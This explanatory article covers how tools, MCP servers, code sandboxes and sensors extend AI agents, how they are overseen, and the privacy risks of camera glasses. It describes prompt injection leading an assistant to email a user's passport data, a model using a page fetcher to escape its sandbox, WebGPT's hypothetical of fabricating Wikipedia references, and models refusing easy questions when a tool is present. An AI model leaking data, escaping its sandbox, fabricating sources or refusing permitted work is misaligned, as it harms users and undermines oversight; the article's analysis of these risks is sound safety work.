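# How sensors, tools and live data extend what AI systems can do, and how that access is overseen

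## How an AI model is connected to the world

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in response to text and, in many current versions, images or sound. On its own, it works only from its training data, which stops at some date, and from what the user sends. It can explain how to change a train booking but can't look up or change one itself. Since about 2021, developers have been connecting these models to other software, such as search engines, databases, browsers and email accounts, and to devices such as cameras and laboratory instruments. These connections supply current information and allow the model's output to have effects outside the conversation. They also give the people responsible for the system more to keep track of.

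An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model, which passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. A *tool* is any operation the harness offers, such as a timetable search, and a *tool call* is the model's structured request to use one. An *observation* is anything that enters the model's input during the task, such as a search result, a photograph or a temperature reading. Usage still varies, and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that "AI agent" has no settled definition.

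### The agent loop

Suppose a traveller messages an assistant to say that the rail company has cancelled the 14:05 to Leeds and to ask for another train that arrives before six. The harness combines the message with descriptions of three tools to form the model's first input. The tools are one that looks up a booking, one that searches the timetable and one that changes a booking. Each description gives the tool's name, a line on its purpose and the arguments it accepts.

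The model replies with two short pieces of structured text and then stops. One names the booking tool, and the other names the timetable tool and gives the two stations and an earliest departure time. The harness reads the two requests, checks their format, attaches the traveller's login and sends them over the internet to the rail company's booking service. The service returns the old booking and a list of trains, which shows that the 14:35 is full, the 15:05 has seats and the 15:50 arrives at 18:10. The harness adds all this to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation.

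On this second pass, the model outputs a request to move the booking to the 15:05. The harness may carry out the request at once, or may first show the traveller a button to confirm it. The booking service makes the change and returns a confirmation number, which the harness passes to the model as another observation. On the third pass, the model replies to the traveller in plain text without calling a tool, so the loop ends.

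The model never acted on the booking directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow in five steps, with the developer's application executing the call in the third. So a model can write "I have rebooked you" when no call has succeeded, and the rail company's records will be unchanged. A request that the harness does not run also has no effect, however the model words it. Because the agent's actions pass through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum calls it a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement.

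Anthropic explains that a model receives a tool's description and its result, but never the code that runs in between. If a booking tool returns "OK" after a failed payment, the model will continue as if the payment had gone through, unless it has another tool to check the payment.

The company that deploys an assistant does not always run the whole harness. For most tools, the company's application executes the call. For web search, page fetching and code execution, Anthropic's servers can do it instead, and they may feed results back to the model several times before the application receives anything. The company then usually reads a record of finished work, which is convenient but gives it no chance to inspect a search before it goes out.

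*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop formally, using notation from the study of decision-making. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and takes an action *a<sub>t</sub>* according to a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*), which gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*) is everything observed and done so far. *ReAct* adds "thoughts" to the available actions. These are free text that joins the context but affects nothing outside it and brings back no observation. "The 15:50 arrives too late" is a thought, while a request to change the booking is an action, which a harness can check against a rule before it takes effect. Because the context includes every earlier observation, a false one received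 at step 2 is still part of the input at step 9 and can keep affecting what the agent does.

### From WebGPT to physical devices

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage and use a few other commands, and the software running it ignored any other output. It learned the format from about 6,000 human demonstrations. A year later, Yao and colleagues got a model to work in a similar loop of issuing commands and reading results without extra training, by putting one to six worked examples in its input. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model produce its own training data by inserting candidate calls to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools into ordinary text. The researchers' software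 ran the calls and kept only those that, together with their results, reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold. The comparison was with the smaller of the model's errors with no call and with a call but no result. Training on the remaining calls taught the model to make calls whose results helped it predict what came next.

Commercial versions followed quickly. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models tuned to return well-formed requests for whatever functions a developer described. OpenAI warned in the announcement that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions, an attack now called prompt injection. It advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before the system sent an email, posted online or bought something. Each new data source still needed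 its own custom connection, so Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered an open standard, MCP, to replace these connections. Computer-using agents, which work from screenshots and send clicks and keystrokes, can operate software that has no programming interface. OpenAI gave developers a ready-made tool for this in March 2025. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), in research preview since August 2026, lets agents read from and write to physical devices.

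### Observation, action and speed

The model a system runs is a poor guide to what the system can do, which also depends on what it can observe, what actions it can take, and how quickly it repeats the cycle of observing and acting. If any of these changes, the system is different even if the model is the same.

Toolformer gives unusually clear evidence that tools extend what a model can observe, because it tests the same model with its tools on and off. On three sets of questions that asked for a missing fact, the model with its tools off did about as well as the original model, which had not been trained to use tools. With tools on, it beat the best of the versions without them by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points, and it also beat GPT-3, a model some 25 times larger. It sent the question to a question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases. These models are small by present standards, but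 the comparison does not depend on their size.

Access to outside information changes the kinds of errors a model makes as well as how many. Yao and colleagues examined 200 attempts at questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, half by a model reasoning alone and half by the same model with a simple Wikipedia tool. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without the tool and none with it. But 23% of the failures with the tool came from searches that returned nothing useful, and faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same step, rose from 16% of failures to 47%. The model scored slightly lower with the tool on this test, 27.4% against 29.4%, but higher on a fact-checking test, 60.9% against 56.3%. Somebody investigating a wrong answer from a connected model therefore also has to check what its sources returned.

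The same model can do more harm when it has more ways to act. If the train-booking assistant can only search the timetable, its worst mistake is a bad recommendation, which the traveller can ignore. If it can also change bookings, the same mistake loses the traveller a seat. With a stored payment card, the mistake costs money, and with access to email, it may reach the traveller's employer. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a malicious instruction that does little inside an isolated agent with narrow permissions could leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

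The loop's speed depends on how long the model takes to write, how long the outside service takes to answer, whether the harness waits for a person, and how many copies run at once. Every tool call adds at least one round trip, and Anthropic warns developers that on light tasks this overhead can exceed the work itself. A slow loop can act on stale information. For example, the seat on the 15:05 may sell while the model is still writing its request. With a fast loop, an assistant that checks fares every few seconds and switches to any cheaper train could change the booking dozens of times, perhaps with a fee for each change, before the traveller next looks at their phone.

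### Reading access and acting access

The most common way to limit such a system is to let it read freely but control what it changes. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read files in its working directory without asking but needs a person's approval before it modifies code or systems, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025). This default is sensible because reading the wrong file usually leaves nothing to repair.

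A tool that retrieves information can also send it out. To fetch a web page, the harness sends an address to someone else's server. That address could contain anything in the agent's context, and the server's owner receives it even if no page comes back. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers therefore block agents from automatically fetching addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

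In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the model stumbled on this tactic, reinforcement learning (training by reward) would probably strengthen it. They judged the actual risk very low because WebGPT could only send search queries and follow existing links, and its abilities fell far short of what it would need to get round that limit. That judgement was reasonable for a system that handled questions from a public forum, but an agent that has just read someone's inbox could leak private information through its search queries. Nakano and colleagues also argued that the burden of proof for giving a model web access, even during training, should grow with its capabilities.

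Tools used only to gather information can still have side effects. A fixed camera just supplies images, but a motorised one also accepts commands to turn and zoom. Those commands are meant only to get a better view, yet they move a physical object, take something else out of view and may bring into view a person who had deliberately stood outside the frame. Similarly, opening an email can mark it as read, and a timetable search that reserves a seat for ten minutes takes that seat off sale.

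It is safer to ask the Frontier Model Forum's three questions about each tool: what data it can access, what it can modify, and whether it can communicate outside the system's boundaries. For example, fetching a web page may send data out even if it modifies nothing, and a camera that turns may change the scene it records without sending any data out.

### What oversight requires

Oversight of an AI system means being able to know what it did, stop it, and correct or undo the result. In the train example, that requires a record of the tool calls, a way to interrupt the assistant, and a way to get the old booking back. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others, since even a perfect record of a non-refundable purchase won't recover the money, and a stop button doesn't help when an action takes half a second.

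A person may be able to watch and interrupt an AI agent but still be unable to undo what it has done. In an example from Anthropic, a person asks an agent to organise some files, and it deletes those it takes to be duplicates and rearranges every folder. The person may have been watching and able to interrupt, but without a backup the deleted files can't be recovered. Anthropic also acknowledges that it is difficult to keep people informed about what an agent is doing. Claude Code displays a running checklist of its plans, but Anthropic has found no obviously right level of detail. Too little leaves people unable to judge whether the work is on track, and too much overwhelms them.

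The more an AI system can observe, the harder it is to know why it acted, because the cause may be in a web page or sensor reading that no person has looked at. If it can also take more kinds of action, the results are harder to undo, because they affect systems that belong to other people. Faster systems also leave people less time to stop them. These problems add up when many agents work in parallel and influence one another. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical for a person to review each output in that setting.

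More oversight also makes agents less useful, because their value comes from working without supervision. A traveller who must approve every timetable search might as well do the searching. Claude Code therefore lets users grant standing permission for routine tasks, which saves effort but means that users no longer approve each action beforehand.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of *least privilege*, a computer security rule that long predates language models, holds that a program should have only the authority its present task needs. This limits the damage from an error or an attack, and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Under this rule, the rail assistant could access one booking for one afternoon, with a price limit, but not the rest of the traveller's account. The rule is hard to apply to agents because their task changes from step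 to step. The Frontier Model Forum describes granting each permission when a task requires it and revoking it straight afterwards as promising, but still an open research question. It adds that this approach fits badly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

Even when a program's authority is limited, it can be unclear whose authority it is using at a given moment. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name chose that file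 for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

No single part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer, but had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Applying least privilege by restricting the compiler to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it. Tymshare tried adding a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that both identify a thing and authorise its use. The customer would supply a capability for the output file and the company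 would supply one for the statistics file, so the compiler would have no file names to mix up.

A language model agent is the same sort of deputy, but in a worse position, because it acts with its user's authority while reading text from many other parties in a single context. Hardy's remedy partly carries over. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already knows. For example, if the customer has selected an order, the refund tool should have no order number parameter, and the application's code should supply the number. OpenAI recommends this to make tool calls more reliable, but it also prevents any text in the context from redirecting the refund to another order. The method works when the application knows the right object in advance. An assistant that must search an inbox to find out which booking its user means has to choose one based partly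 on what other people have written.

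## Browsing, programming interfaces and code execution

The rail assistant's developer chose three narrow tools for it. Many agents have broader ones, such as web search, access to dozens of business applications, control of a whole screen or a place to run code. They use the same loop, but broader tools make it harder for a developer to list beforehand what an agent might do with them.

### Search, page fetching and function calls

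A search tool takes a query and returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The model picks an address and passes it to a page fetcher. The harness downloads the page, converts it to text and adds it to the context. Retrieval from an organisation's own documents works the same way, with a private index in place of the web.

The model reads the version of a document that the harness supplies, so the conversion affects the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released in September 2026 in two versions with stricter and looser safeguards, gives an example from OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. The previous model, Mythos 5, scored 67.1% when the harness supplied the bulletins as extracted text. Fable 5, the version of that model with stricter safeguards, scored 57.9% when the software company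 Databricks tested it on images of the pages.

Anthropic found in internal tests that if a fetcher accepted any address a model wrote, the model could use it to make arbitrary web requests and to run code outside its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain the model. Anthropic now restricts the fetcher in one of its main tests to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results or in links on fetched pages.

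An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to others. To let a model use one, a developer describes each operation with a *schema*, a machine-readable list of the inputs it accepts and their types. The schema for a timetable search might require two station names and accept an optional earliest departure time. The model fills in these fields, and the harness or the receiving service can reject a request that lacks a station. But this check covers only the request's form, so it won't catch a search for trains to Newport in Essex when the traveller meant Newport in Wales.

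Long sequences of valid calls often fail too. AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, places an agent in a simulated business with 47 applications. Given one instruction, the agent must find the right operations and make dozens of interdependent calls while following the business's policy documents. Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of the tasks. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 41.4% for that model, a rival released the same month.

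### Discovering tools through MCP

Function calling is the exchange between a model and its harness. MCP covers a different exchange, in which the harness finds and uses tools that somebody else runs. An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the part of the harness that connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the standard's July 2026 version, sets out the messages that pass between them:

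1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs.
2. The harness puts these descriptions into the model's context. As a guide from AI Engineer explains, it can first adapt them to the format that the particular model uses for function calls.
3. The model outputs a request, and the client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server.
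4. The server carries out the operation and returns a result, which it marks as an error if the operation failed. The harness adds the result to the context.

Error messages matter more for AI agents than for ordinary software, because an agent can act on them. If an agent requests a train on a past date, the server can reply that the date must be in the future, and the agent can correct its request without a programmer's help.

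The server's operator writes the descriptions that the model uses to choose tools. A tool may also include notes about its behaviour, which the standard requires clients to treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The July 2026 version also changed how servers keep track of work that spans several requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of sessions, which had linked a client's successive requests. A shop's server, for example, now returns an identifier for a new basket, and the model must repeat it in every later call. This creates a small version of Hardy's confused deputy problem, since the model could pick up the wrong identifier from something it has read. The protocol's developers therefore warn that the identifier is "a name, not a capability", and that a server with user accounts should check on every call whether the caller may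 use that basket.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 of these tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of the tools take actions.

### Screen control and code execution

When software has no API, or none that the agent's user can access, the harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model. The model returns an action, such as a click at specific pixel coordinates or some text to type. The harness performs the action, then repeats the cycle with a new screenshot.

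With screen control, an agent can use every button available under its user's login, and there is no list of permitted operations to review. Records are also harder to read. A log entry for an API call might give the operation "cancel booking" and a booking number, while a log of screen control gives the position of a click, which means little without the screenshot.

AI systems that operate a computer through its screen are still slow and often leave tasks unfinished. OSWorld 2.0 sets 108 long tasks on a live Linux computer and allows up to 500 actions for each. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. In the remaining attempts, it missed at least one required step, which could leave records half-updated on a real computer. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on an offline version of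 the test, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Code execution is the most general of these tools. The model writes a program, the harness runs it in a sandbox, and the output or error message goes back into the context. If the program fails, the model can revise it and try again.

A model that can execute code can make tools that nobody gave it. For example, an agent that has to read a value from a curve on a chart, but has no measuring tool, can write a program that finds the curve's pixels and converts their position into the chart's units. What the agent can do is then limited by the files, software and network connections inside the sandbox, rather than by its list of tools. If a developer removes the page-fetching tool but leaves the sandbox connected to the internet, the agent can still fetch a page with a few lines of code.

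### The same model with and without tools

A clean way to measure what tools contribute is to test one model on the same questions with and without them. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how training affects tool use, did this with 6,431 questions, a zoom tool and code execution, removing the tools' schemas from the model's input for the second run. The gain is the accuracy with tools minus the accuracy without them, calculated over all the questions, including those the model answered without using the tools available to it.

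Anthropic published similar pairs of scores for three of its models on four tests. Each cell below gives the score without tools, then with tools.

| Test | Tools added | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Search, page fetching, code | 60.9% → 65.0% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 56.6% → 63.6% |
| Chartography | Code, image cropping | 42.6% → 86.2% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% |
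| BenchCAD | Code, image cropping | 0.437 → 0.843 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf | Code, image cropping | 85.4% → 85.1% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% |

Chartography tests how well a model reads values from specialised charts, such as contour maps and survival curves. In BenchCAD, the model is given pictures of an industrial part and writes a program that reproduces its shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's score on both tests. With tools, the model can measure an image or look at its draft of the part and correct it.

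Tools raise scores much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions written to resist a quick web search, and the gains seem to shrink as models improve. According to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers, tools added 10.8 percentage points for GPT-5.5, which scored 41.4% without them, 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 49.8%, and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. The developers did not all use the same set-up, so the trend is only rough. Because the exam is published, models with search may also find the answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, used another model to look for runs that had retrieved answers, and marked those runs wrong.

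Tools sometimes help very little or not at all. On 49 research-level mathematics problems, attempted four times each, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a difference of five answers out of 196. On GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of long professional documents, tools made no real difference to Fable 5.1, although they helped the two other models.

Tools can also make a model worse at things it already does well. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They then repeated the questions with a related but useless tool available, such as an astronomical data lookup for the planet question. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. When asked which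 instrument measures wind speed with a weather tool available, for example, it no longer answered "anemometer" and replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool present, and GPT-OSS 20B lost about one percentage point. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%, but with such an instruction models also used tools they needed somewhat less. Models newer than most of these are now in use, and the exact figures may not apply to them.

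Models also call tools when they don't need them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models averaged 0.93 tool calls even on simple questions. Gemini 3's average score was 11.49% lower with tools than with reasoning alone, which the researchers attribute to needless calls that filled the context with irrelevant material.

### Added or revealed capability

Tools can give a model information that it could not produce by reasoning, such as today's weather in Paris or the contents of somebody's inbox, so they do more than bring out abilities it already had. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, gives a score of 86.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Without tools or extended reasoning, the model scored 24.0%, and some of that probably came from answers in its training data. Because both tools and extended reasoning were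 removed, the gap between the scores can't all be attributed to search.

The objection is stronger for Chartography, where the model had the same image and the highest reasoning setting in both runs. It could presumably have written the same measuring program without tools, but it couldn't have run it. In that sense, the sandbox revealed a programming ability the model already had. But the program's output was new to the model, and the score of 42.6% suggests that the model could seldom work out the right values by itself. Reading such charts reliably took both the model and the sandbox.

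Tools that let a model take actions add less knowledge than one might think. Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that a model without tools lists the steps and "you become its hands". A user carrying out those steps may notice that one would delete the wrong file. A tool that carries them out directly is faster, but it removes the person who might have stopped.

The results from Paturi and colleagues concern what a model reveals, since its knowledge stayed the same while its answers changed. The researchers also repeated the easy questions after the model had successfully used the tool earlier in the conversation. This recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers that had been lost when the model was given the tool, but it lost another 232 that had survived. A small average gain from tools may therefore hide large effects in both directions.

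An ability that a tool only reveals can still be a safety concern, because the model already has it. Any customer who can send the model requests can connect a sandbox and use the ability, whether or not the developer's own product includes a sandbox.

### Combinations of tools

A model can combine tools because their results all enter the same context. It can copy anything it has read with one tool into its next request to another, without a developer having to link the two.

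Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to register them for a conference. The assistant can read the worker's mail, fetch web pages and send messages. It fetches the conference page and finds instructions for attendees to email their passport number and home address. It finds both in an old visa application in the worker's mailbox and sends them to the email address on the page. Each tool worked as intended, but if the page is fraudulent, or the worker only meant to attend online, the assistant has sent private details to a stranger and can't recall them.

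Each of these tools would have been fairly limited on its own. An assistant that can only read mail has no obvious way to pass on what it finds. One that can only fetch web pages can't read the mailbox, and one that can only send messages would have had to ask the worker for the passport number.

Such an attack can work with only two of the tools. Surapani and colleagues note that an inbox holds private data and also receives text from strangers, so the request for a passport number could have arrived by email instead of through a web page. Combining email with page fetching is also risky, because a system can send data out in the address of a page it requests.

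The number of possible pairs of tools grows quickly. Each of *n* tools can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three tools make 3 pairs and ten make 45. Toolathlon, a test of office and research work that Anthropic also ran, offers agents more than 600 tools, which make at least 179,700 pairs. Adding one more tool to 600 creates 600 new pairs. The formula measures how much there is to check, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is, because most pairs are harmless and it leaves out combinations of three or more tools.

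Nobody can review 179,700 pairs of tools by hand. A more practical method is to ask the Frontier Model Forum's three questions about each tool's access and effects, which takes 1,800 answers for 600 tools. The developer can then look closely at any agent that can both read private data and send information out. This method relies on accurate answers, and Anthropic's page fetcher shows that a tool can have access or effects its developers didn't expect.

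Combining tools from different suppliers creates further problems. Two MCP servers may each offer a tool called "search", and a harness that mixes them up could send a private query to the wrong company. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) cites MCP-SafetyBench, a benchmark which showed that work across several servers carries risks that isolated tests miss. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorising agents and list how to limit the combined effect of many actions among the main unsolved problems.

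### Safety tests and later tools

A system with tools can do more than a test without them shows. If reading charts were a dangerous skill and a regulator had set a limit of 50% on Chartography, Fable 5.1 would have been under the limit without tools, at 42.6%, but well over it with them, at 86.2%. A system can also score lower with tools, as Flash-Lite did when it fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. Such a drop matters when the ability being tested is protective, such as recognising a fraudulent request.

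The surrounding software can change a safety result just as much. On an internal OpenAI test of harmful behaviour during computer use, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar game-like environments, sensibly reports GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% together with the harness that produced it, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

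Even a test with tools covers only the tools that were present. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that the risks change as developers deploy models in more and different contexts. With MCP, the tools can change while the model and the harness stay the same. The standard lets a server change its list of tools at any time, and it recommends but doesn't require notifying clients that have asked for such updates. An agent may therefore gain a new tool, such as one for making payments, soon after passing its tests.

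The list of tools may also depend on the permissions of the account that requests it, so a tester with a restricted account could examine fewer tools than a customer with full access would have on the same server and the same day. To make a result usable later, a tester would need to record the tools, their descriptions and the account's permissions along with the score. The harness could then compare each new list with that record and withhold any unfamiliar tool until somebody has assessed it alongside the tools already there.

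## Cameras, microphones and wearable devices

A camera or microphone picks up whatever is nearby, including things that nobody meant to record, unlike a booking service, which holds information that somebody entered. Before general models, the software behind a sensor usually did one job. A shop might have a camera over its door and a program that counted customers. If the manager later wanted to know how many had pushchairs, a programmer had to write or train a new one. A general model can answer from the same pictures as soon as the manager types the question, and it can also give an opinion on whether a cashier looks ill.

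It is therefore hard to say in advance what a sensor will collect. A notice that reads "camera for counting customers" may be accurate on the day the shop puts it up and wrong a year later, even if nobody has touched the camera.

### From signal to inference

A camera records light as a grid of numbers. The model's image encoder typically divides the grid into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question. Nothing in this process limits the model to the main subject. In a photograph of a child at a kitchen table, the model may also be able to read the address on an envelope behind the child.

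Many older voice assistants converted speech to text and worked only from the text. A model that takes in sound directly from a microphone also receives the speaker's accent, any coughs, and background sounds such as a station announcement. Researchers had already trained specialised programs to detect sensitive traits from speech. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether general audio models have learned to do the same without anyone intending it.

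A location record contains little more than a position and a time, but a phone's usual location at night is probably its owner's home, and its usual location on weekdays is probably their workplace. If the phone is also at a third address every Tuesday evening, a model can look up the address, find that it is a clinic and suggest a reason for the visits, even though none of the records mentions health.

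A recorded screen needs the least interpretation because much of it is already text. An assistant might save a screenshot every few seconds and index the words so that its user can later ask for "the hotel Maria recommended". The index will also contain Maria's other messages, including any she had set to disappear after a day.

### Locating and profiling people

Signs, buildings and surroundings can reveal where a photograph was taken even after its location tag is deleted. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models on 300 images, and one leading model placed 49% of them within a kilometre of the right spot. Every model's mean error was much larger than its median error because some very bad guesses pulled up the average. The researchers suspect that the models look for one decisive clue and guess vaguely when there is none.

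Models did much worse in *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of photographs from Korea. From the image alone, the best model came within 100 metres in only 3.52% of cases. That target is ten times stricter than a kilometre, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Captions with explicit details raised the share of photographs that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, placed within a kilometre from 3.06% to 21.85%, and the best models passed 45%. The wording of a post can therefore help a model locate it more than switching to a stronger model would.

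Running a model as an agent also helps. In *GEO-Detective* (2025), an agent designed to work out where photographs were taken more than halved the share of "unknown" answers. All three studies date from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Photographs also reveal personal traits, some much more easily than others. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) gave six models synthetic personal profiles, first as text alone and then with pictures. With pictures, the average score for inferring a person's sex rose from 18.53 to 92.92. Random guessing would score higher than 18.53, so the models presumably often gave no answer when they had only text, and part of the gain may come from their answering more often. Income remained hard to infer, and every model scored below 6.

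Considering one picture at a time also understates the risk. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites research in which signals from several images produced increasingly detailed profiles of a person. Smart glasses can supply such images all day. Yet in November 2025, *The Pervasive Blind Spot* described inference from everyday personal videos as still largely unexplored.

### Recognising faces

In 2024, two Harvard students showed that footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses could be linked to outside face-recognition systems to identify strangers in public. Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* (2026) reports that Meta had left face recognition out of the first generation of these glasses, citing ethical concerns. The students didn't need Meta's cooperation because other services identified the people in the footage.

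Meta later developed its own system, called NameTag. In June 2026, WIRED found dormant code for it in the phone app for the glasses. According to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026), the code was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed it a day later. PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the software would have turned each face into a biometric signature and compared it with signatures on the wearer's phone. Meta says it has shipped nothing to consumers and has made no final decision about the feature.

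### People who never agreed

When an app asks to use a camera, the device's owner usually answers. The owner can consent for themselves, but not for everyone else in range. Passers-by may not know about the camera. Household members may know about a microphone in the living room but have no practical way to avoid it, especially if they are children or employees. A screen-recording assistant can also capture messages from people who are somewhere else, where no light or sound on the device could warn them.

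European law deals with part of this problem by separating the wearer's duties from the company's. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out its preliminary view in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts purely personal and household activities. In the Board's view, this exemption covers a wearer who shares a photo only with a friend, but not one who posts it on a public account. It never covers the company whose AI system analyses the photo, and that company can't rely on the wearer to inform the people in it.

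A company could hardly ask all those people for permission. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026) that the EDPB considers consent invalid if it is obtained after the recording. The company could instead argue that its legitimate interests justify the processing, which requires a case-by-case assessment. The EDPB thinks this argument would be particularly hard to make for AI training, which bystanders wouldn't reasonably expect.

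Some of the most serious complaints concern training. Two Swedish newspapers reported in February 2026 that workers at a Kenyan contractor were labelling footage from Meta's glasses to train AI. Forbes India's *Why Meta’s Ray-Ban smart glasses are causing a privacy scandal* reports that the workers described seeing credit card details and people undressing, often when the wearer hadn't realised the camera was on. More than 70 people who owned the glasses or appeared in recordings have since sued Meta, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026). Meta denies the allegations and says it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

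### What Meta's glasses store and signal

Help Net Security reports that photos and videos taken with Meta's glasses stay on the wearer's phone unless the wearer shares them with an AI or cloud service. Recordings of spoken requests go to the cloud by default, and Meta can keep them for up to a year. In September 2026, Meta announced an opt-out for pictures that accompany a question to its assistant. RBC-Ukraine's *Приватність на першому місці* explains that if a wearer opts out, Meta will use the picture only to answer the question and delete it immediately afterwards, but that the opt-out doesn't cover voice recordings.

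Kimery (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters*, reports that the assistant in Meta's smart glasses can analyse the wearer's surroundings without turning on the recording light on the frame. Meta says this is because it uses the picture to answer a question and doesn't save it to the wearer's gallery.

| What the glasses capture | Where it goes | What a bystander can notice |
|---|---|---|
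| Photo or video for the wearer's gallery | The wearer's phone | The recording light |
| Picture for a question to the assistant | Meta's servers, with an opt-out from storage and training | Perhaps the spoken question, but no recording light |
| Spoken request | Meta's servers, for up to a year by default | The wearer speaking |

Meta's distinction makes sense to a wearer worried about stored footage, but it offers a bystander much less reassurance, because a model can work out where the bystander is or read the letter in their hand without saving the picture.

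### Permissions and recording lights

Phones and computers generally require an app to get the owner's permission before it uses the camera, microphone, location or screen. This lets the owner stop a torch app from listening to conversations. But permission to use a sensor doesn't limit what the app may infer from its data. For example, an app given camera access to scan receipts can also describe the kitchen behind them.

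The permissions a wearer sets in an app also fail when the device is insecure. In September and October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses, priced from under €100 to over €500. Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice* reports that weaknesses in several pairs could let a stranger nearby view recordings or operate the camera.

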